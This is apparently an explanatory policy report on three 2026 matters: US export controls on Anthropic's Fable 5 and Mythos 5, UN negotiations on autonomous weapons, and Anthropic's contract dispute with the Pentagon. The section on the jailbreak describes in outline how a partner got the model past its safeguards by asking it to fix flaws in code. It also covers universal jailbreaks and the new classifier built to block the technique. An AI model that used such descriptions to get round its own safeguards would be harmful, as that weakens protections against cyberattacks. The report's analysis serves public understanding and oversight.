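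Bloomberg saw a copy of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary.

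Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why limiting access by nationality works poorly for a cloud service. People sign up with an email address, they can disguise their location with cheap software, and nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. Passport checks like those in Anthropic's cyber programme could have identified most American users, but Anthropic could not have introduced them overnight or used them for a mass-market product.

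| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its new models to a small group of partners |
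| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |
| August 3 | The White House announces that its framework is complete |

On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The Commerce Department removed the remaining controls four days later, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

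Even then, the government kept some influence over Mythos 5. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to its other American and foreign partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, which he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official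 also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless set out the lawyer's case for acting so fast. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards.

Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of frontier models.

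Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

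Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised an open letter that more than 40 people signed within two days, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 100. The letter's signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

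If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But the tests do not rule out a better one. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public much of what Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. Officials therefore had reason to take a weakness in the safeguards seriously, even if the first example was trivial.

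That concern does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. The Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

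### OpenAI's limited preview

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but did not release it to the public. It had shown the government what the new models could do and then, at the government's request, offered them first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. Axios reported that the company also called such government reviews unsustainable.

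Some reports went further and described the government as having a say over which companies were on the list, which the White House disputes. If a developer only tells officials who its early customers are, it still decides whom to serve, but if officials must approve each one, the government is in effect licensing customers, with no published rules and no appeal. The executive order allows an arrangement between these two, because it asks developers and the government to select partners together.

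### The framework nobody has published

On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials discussed the framework with a handful of large companies. The officials planned to give the details only to companies that take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

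According to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, the framework would exempt cheaper "open" models, which people can download. The exemption would spare small developers the review, but it would also apply to some models with cyber abilities like those that Anthropic and the security experts pointed to in June.

Companies outside the meetings had other complaints. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a concern in the industry that a developer cannot easily volunteer for a review whose terms it has never seen.

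In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the text. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. Semafor reported that Protect Democracy, another non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and records on the legal authority behind it.

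The text was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version is known as of early December 2026.

The June controls have not returned, although the government still helps to vet applicants for the highest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

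### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Usually BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and every company that sells them must follow the same rules.

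With an "is informed" letter, BIS can instead tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic was of this kind, and it cited two provisions:

| Provision | What it allows | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
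| Section 744.22 of the regulations | A licence requirement where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia | The order covered foreigners of every nationality |
| Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code's Title 50, part of the 2018 act | Interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security | The statute also calls for consultation between agencies and public notice |

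The models' reported cyber abilities give some support for using the first provision, since a foreign intelligence service could plausibly want them. However, Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreign person in the world. Four House members, two from each party, asked about the second provision in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the notice process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

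The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave the weights of a controlled model to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, the law would treat that as an export to India. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

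Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case for export control. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users. It would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might need to repair the safeguards.

### Is answering a prompt a "release"?

A French student in Boston who asks Fable 5 to check a computer program, for example, receives text but doesn't see the model's weights, design or source code. The order was valid for this student only if Anthropic "released" technology by answering. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating an answer as a release "a considerable stretch" and concludes that without a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

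Earlier official guidance supports that conclusion. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

The government could reply that a model differs from ordinary cloud software because foreign developers can copy some of its abilities by distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay finds a close parallel in object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code.

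Another argument in the government's favour is that a model's answers might be controlled. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. If a model explained how to build a controlled radar component, that explanation might qualify, and the user would clearly have received it. Just Security had made this argument before the dispute, and Rozenshtein thinks it could apply to outputs that help with cyberattacks.

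However, this theory fits the June order poorly. Lutnick's letter named two models but did not specify any kind of answer, or the controlled items that the answers would help to develop. Most answers to the French student would not qualify. The theory would support an order to block certain answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards could not be trusted to block those answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts on that point.

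The department could not rely on a listed control for model weights either. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it rests on a different statute that protects "informational materials" such as publications, and that protection might cover an AI model's answers.

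In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the order take the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks the power to control remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a power into law to end doubts about whether it exists.

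A court might have settled the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. In February the Supreme Court had struck down the president's emergency tariffs in a case where that doctrine was central.

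Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on Commerce's legal theory, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

### Has licensing arrived without a law?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer may refuse an early review, but few companies with billions of dollars at stake would risk it now that they know the government can shut their models down overnight.

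The executive order does not rule out mandatory licensing. Its disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Commerce imposed a licence requirement ten days later, but did so under export law, so the requirement did not contradict the order's wording.

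The charge is plainly true of the June letter, which forbade Anthropic to serve foreigners without permission, but it is harder to prove of the framework. No known rule forbids a developer to release a model without review, and a company might accept a short delay because it wants the government's help in finding problems. Anthropic's experience also complicates the idea that companies cooperate to protect themselves. It had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and it still received the order three days after release. An early review under the framework does not assure a company that it may go ahead, as a licence normally would.

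This unpredictability does harm abroad. Lawfare reported a loss of trust among foreign users after the shutdown, and Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls.

### Proposed repairs

Most of the proposals would let the government stop a dangerous release. Anthropic itself supports such a power, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. The proposals differ mainly on who should judge the danger.

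The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in independent research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers, and having the government's standards agency publish criteria for trusted partners. Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping secret the rules on which hospitals or banks may have early access.

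Developers also need to know what kind of jailbreak would justify an order. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on the third, because it took little more than a request to fix some code. Officials could not use such a scale until someone decides how to combine the scores and what total justifies a ban. The companies that would face the ban should not make that decision alone.

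Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within existing law. Once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a temporary control describing them. Every developer could then check whether its models need a licence, instead of waiting for a letter.

Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would normally have 30 days to examine a model before release. In an emergency, it would check the claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. An independent body would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The company could also challenge the decision in court. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats, while a narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and closer monitoring.

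The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The graded remedies would probably have helped more, since Anthropic could have repaired the safeguards while most customers kept access. The 72-hour check would be feasible only if the agency already knew the model well from its pre-release review.

Such an agency would also need far more money. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

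## What would limits on autonomous weapons say?

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors and software determine what it attacks and when, without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has pressed governments for years to limit such weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, an autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

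Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict how armed forces use the others. The proposals apply to the whole weapon, whatever software it contains, so they don't use compute thresholds. An image-recognition program that runs on a small drone is far below any such threshold in US or European law.

### Three test cases

A UN group of governmental experts has drafted a definition of autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Describing the target in advance does not count as intervening.

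The group agreed on a revised definition in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the definition covers a weapon if it is capable of working this way. Some delegations had wanted the definition to depend on the weapon's purpose or main function instead, but the group did not adopt their proposals.

The Phalanx gun on American warships uses radar to track incoming missiles. In automatic mode it fires by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to react. The crew can stop it, but nobody approves each target, so it is an autonomous weapon even though it is purely defensive.

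A **loitering munition** is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches for radar transmitters and dives into them, so it is autonomous. A munition that follows one tank an operator has picked out on a video screen is not autonomous, even if it steers itself after losing its radio link. The chair drew the line between these cases. An officer who picks out a particular enemy formation has chosen the targets, but if the officer enters only a class such as "tanks", the weapon selects them. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so it covers a munition that can work either way.

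A language model that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer must approve each target before anyone fires, because a person intervenes between selection and attack. This is true even if the officer spends ten seconds on each approval and never rejects a target. But if the software launches a strike unless the officer objects in time, the model and the weapon together are an autonomous weapon.

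The last case is the definition's biggest gap, because an army could let a model choose nearly all of its targets and stay outside the rules by having someone press a button.

### Ban some weapons and restrict the rest

The experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already ban blinding lasers and restrict landmines and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

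Many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the others. The December 2025 draft prohibits using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also prohibits aiming autonomous weapons at civilians. The laws of war already forbid nearly all of this for any weapon. The rule on effects is the most useful part because it bars commanders from using weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict.

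For all other autonomous weapons, the draft asks states to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by several means:

- restricting the weapon to military targets and limiting the types it may attack
- limiting how long it operates and how many attacks it can make
- confining it to a defined area
- keeping it under a responsible chain of command
- making sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it disables itself
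- preventing it from significantly changing its own mission without human action

Limiting how long a weapon can fly also limits the area it can reach. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes can reach any point within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. With a five-minute limit, it can reach only about 8 kilometres, an area of about 220 square kilometres. An officer can check the smaller area for villages and hospitals much more thoroughly. But the draft contains no figures, and it uses "should" for these measures, so two armies could both follow it and set very different limits.

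The text became weaker before the group adopted it on September 4, 2026. The chair deleted a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week, he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

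Governments discussed the result the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Both matter especially for AI, because a software update can change which objects a weapon recognises as targets.

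### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed at people. In a December 2025 position paper, it describes unpredictable weapons as those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would confine all other autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiation but proposed two additions. One would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is much less likely to change status than a civilian bus, which is a lawful target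 while it carries troops but may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. An earlier draft included the "by nature" restriction, but it was gone by August.

The ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people starts from a similar problem. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon would have to recognise both. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

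Critics can reply that the ban makes an odd distinction, since it would forbid an attack on armed soldiers in an empty desert but permit one on a tank, whose crew would die too. If recognising surrender is only a technical problem, better sensors might one day solve it. But many supporters of the ban would object to the autonomous targeting of humans even if the weapons became more accurate. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president called such targeting "a moral red line", as The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

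### What governments decided in November 2026

Guterres had asked states to start treaty negotiations by the end of 2026, but the convention's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties told the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it should be binding only after the group has drafted it.

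| Government | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms; wants more work on how existing law applies |
| Russia | Sees no need for new restrictions; each state should decide how to keep control |
| China | Supports developing rules within the convention, by consensus |
| India | Wants longer discussions and no stigma on the technology; opposes parallel forums |
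| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed negotiating a binding protocol |

In a 2022 working paper, China supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by a list of features that includes being impossible to stop once started and evolving by learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would permit more than it seems to.

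The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. More states have voted for action in general at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India voted against, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution that called for completing the experts' text with a view to future negotiations. This time the United States joined Russia in voting against.

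Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked only for "elements" of an instrument. But the consensus rule still applies, so any party can insist on a non-binding text in 2028 or block the text.

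Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. No country could then block the treaty, but the countries that matter most would probably not join. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it in 2025.

### The American directive

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any class of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each attack. An officer who switches on a weapon for a given area and period may be exercising enough judgement to comply.

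The directive relies mainly on review by senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

Supervised missile-defence guns that protect a crewed ship or a base are exempt from the senior review. "Semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt, even when software proposed those targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

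The directive gives more detail than the UN text on who must check what. But it binds only the department, whose leaders can rewrite it. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to submit yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons through 2029. A company's contract might set a stricter limit, as Anthropic sought in its dispute with the Pentagon.

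### Human control of nuclear weapons

Some nuclear powers have made narrower promises. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no equivalent public commitment. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system built to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. Reports suggest that officers in a bunker still have to act.

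The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so either country could keep to it and still let AI interpret the satellite data that prompts the decision. The American commitment of 2022 also covers actions that inform the president. This matters because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A person who receives only a computer's conclusion has little basis for making that judgment.

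None of these commitments includes inspections, but governments have strong reasons to keep them, since no leader gains from giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

### Autonomy in current wars

There is little public evidence of weapons choosing their own targets. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link, against retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that any drone had picked its own target. A Ukrainian developer said in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few strikes without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has since said that a Russian drone, the V2U, can find and select targets by itself. ABC News cites activists who believe that such weapons have been used in a few instances but not widely.

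Software that takes over after a person has chosen the target is much better documented. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and pilots, so developers have added programs that guide the drone over the last stretch of its flight. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These drones fall outside the UN definition as long as they can only follow a target that an operator picked.

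Israel's war in Gaza gives the clearest example of software that proposes targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, despite knowing that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. The Israeli army denied using a system to identify militants and described the software as a database that analysts consult. If the officers' account is right, the most consequential use of targeting software so far would fall outside any treaty on autonomous weapons, because people approved the strikes.

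### Who is responsible for a wrong strike?

A court can usually convict someone of a war crime only if that person meant to commit it or knew what would happen. Human Rights Watch and others argue that autonomous weapons therefore leave an accountability gap. If a weapon sent to find tanks hits an ambulance, the commander did not intend that, and the programmer never knew about the attack.

The December 2025 draft says that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine and that states must ensure individual accountability. This settles who should be responsible but gives prosecutors no more evidence of intent. The draft's duties to test weapons, train operators and investigate incidents would probably help more. A court could then consider whether a commander had ignored a weapon's known limits, which is easier to prove than an intention to kill civilians.

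### Would autonomous weapons kill more civilians?

Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm in war. The claim deserves attention because a machine does not panic, seek revenge or fire to save its own life.

Whether it holds depends heavily on where an army uses the weapon. Take a recognition program that detects 95 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a city with 100 military vehicles among 10,000, it would select 95 military and 99 civilian vehicles, so more than half its targets would be civilian. On a front line where 9,000 of 10,000 vehicles are military, it would select 8,550 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. Each target it selected would be about 400 times more likely to be civilian in the city than on the front line. This supports the ICRC's emphasis on keeping autonomous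 weapons away from civilians, since even a tenfold improvement in accuracy would matter less than where the weapon is used.

### Speed and escalation

Military planners argue that human approval takes too long and is sometimes impossible to get. A missile-defence gun that waited for permission would fire too late, and a drone that needs permission cannot attack once the enemy jams its radio. An army that had to get approval could lose to one that did not.

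However, the UN text would not require human approval for each shot. It would leave missile-defence guns lawful, and it does not cover drones that only follow a target a person has chosen. The argument about speed is strongest against a total ban, which few governments propose.

Speed also makes supervision less reliable. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified the British plane as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired. A British inquiry found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

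The same kind of error could start a battle between two armed forces. If one navy's autonomous boat misreads a manoeuvre and fires, the other side's boats might fire back before any commander knows what has happened. Limits on the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself would give commanders a chance to stop the exchange.

### Can anyone check a software setting?

Inspectors can count missiles and measure warheads, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval, and its owner can change that with a software update after they leave. Reading the software would help only if the state also proved that its weapons in use run the same version. Governments are unlikely to let inspectors read it at all. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

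A definition based on capability makes inspection somewhat easier, since nobody has to prove which mode the operator used. But it leaves open whether a drone is capable of choosing targets if it has the necessary camera and processor but not yet the program. Counting such drones as capable would cover many ordinary ones, while excluding them would let a state store the program separately and install it when war begins.

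In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards. Each weapon system would record the sensor data and the operator's commands for every attack. The state would keep these records secret but compute a digital fingerprint of each one. If another state alleged a violation, inspectors could ask for the record of that attack and compare it with the fingerprint. The method would expose later tampering, but not an approval the state had faked at the time. It would also be hard to run during a war.

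Outsiders can see evidence of whether some limits are being followed. Battery size caps how long a munition can fly, wreckage may show which sensors it carried, and manufacturers advertise what their products can do. A ban on selling weapons that seek out and attack people would therefore be easier to enforce than a duty to exercise enough judgement before each attack.

A treaty can also work without inspectors. The protocol on blinding lasers has none, and armies have not made such lasers a regular weapon. But armies had little need of them, whereas drones that keep working despite jamming are valuable to every army that faces it.

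## Can anyone limit what a military does with a model?

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, so for now any limit on military AI has to come from national law, an armed force's own rules or the company that supplies the model. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to two contractual limits, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since reached opposite results.

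### What civilian AI laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including private contractors. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of each member country, and that international law is a better framework for regulating the use of lethal force.

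The word "exclusively" determines how the Act treats a dual-use product. For example, the Act does not apply to a program that picks out vehicles in satellite images if the maker sells it only to armies. If the maker also sells it to insurers, the program has to meet the Act's requirements, but the Act still does not regulate how an army uses it. If an army lends its own version to the police for ordinary police work, the Act covers that use and the police must make sure the program complies.

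The exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that offers a model on the European market must therefore still document it, and in some cases test it, even if an army is among its customers. These duties don't limit what the army does with the model.

American state laws have a similar limit. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The state could not have gone much further, because the US Constitution largely prevents states from regulating federal operations.

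### The government's own rules

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that listed forbidden uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not take humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and supervision by trained staff.

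A president issued these instructions, and a later president could withdraw them. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the framework. That did not by itself cancel the framework, but Pentagon policy soon moved away from such limits. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reports that his memo announced the change under the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

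The government also proposed contract terms that would let it freely use all the AI tools it buys, for civilian as well as military work. The terms were still a proposal in late June, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat those two restrictions as a security risk, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

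That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

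A promise to obey the law would not have settled the concerns about surveillance or autonomous weapons. American agencies can buy some location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. Few agencies have the staff to piece together the lives of millions of people from such records, but a model could do it without anyone breaking the law. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban any class of autonomous weapon.

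On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

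### Two designations in two courts

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
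| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25, 2026) |

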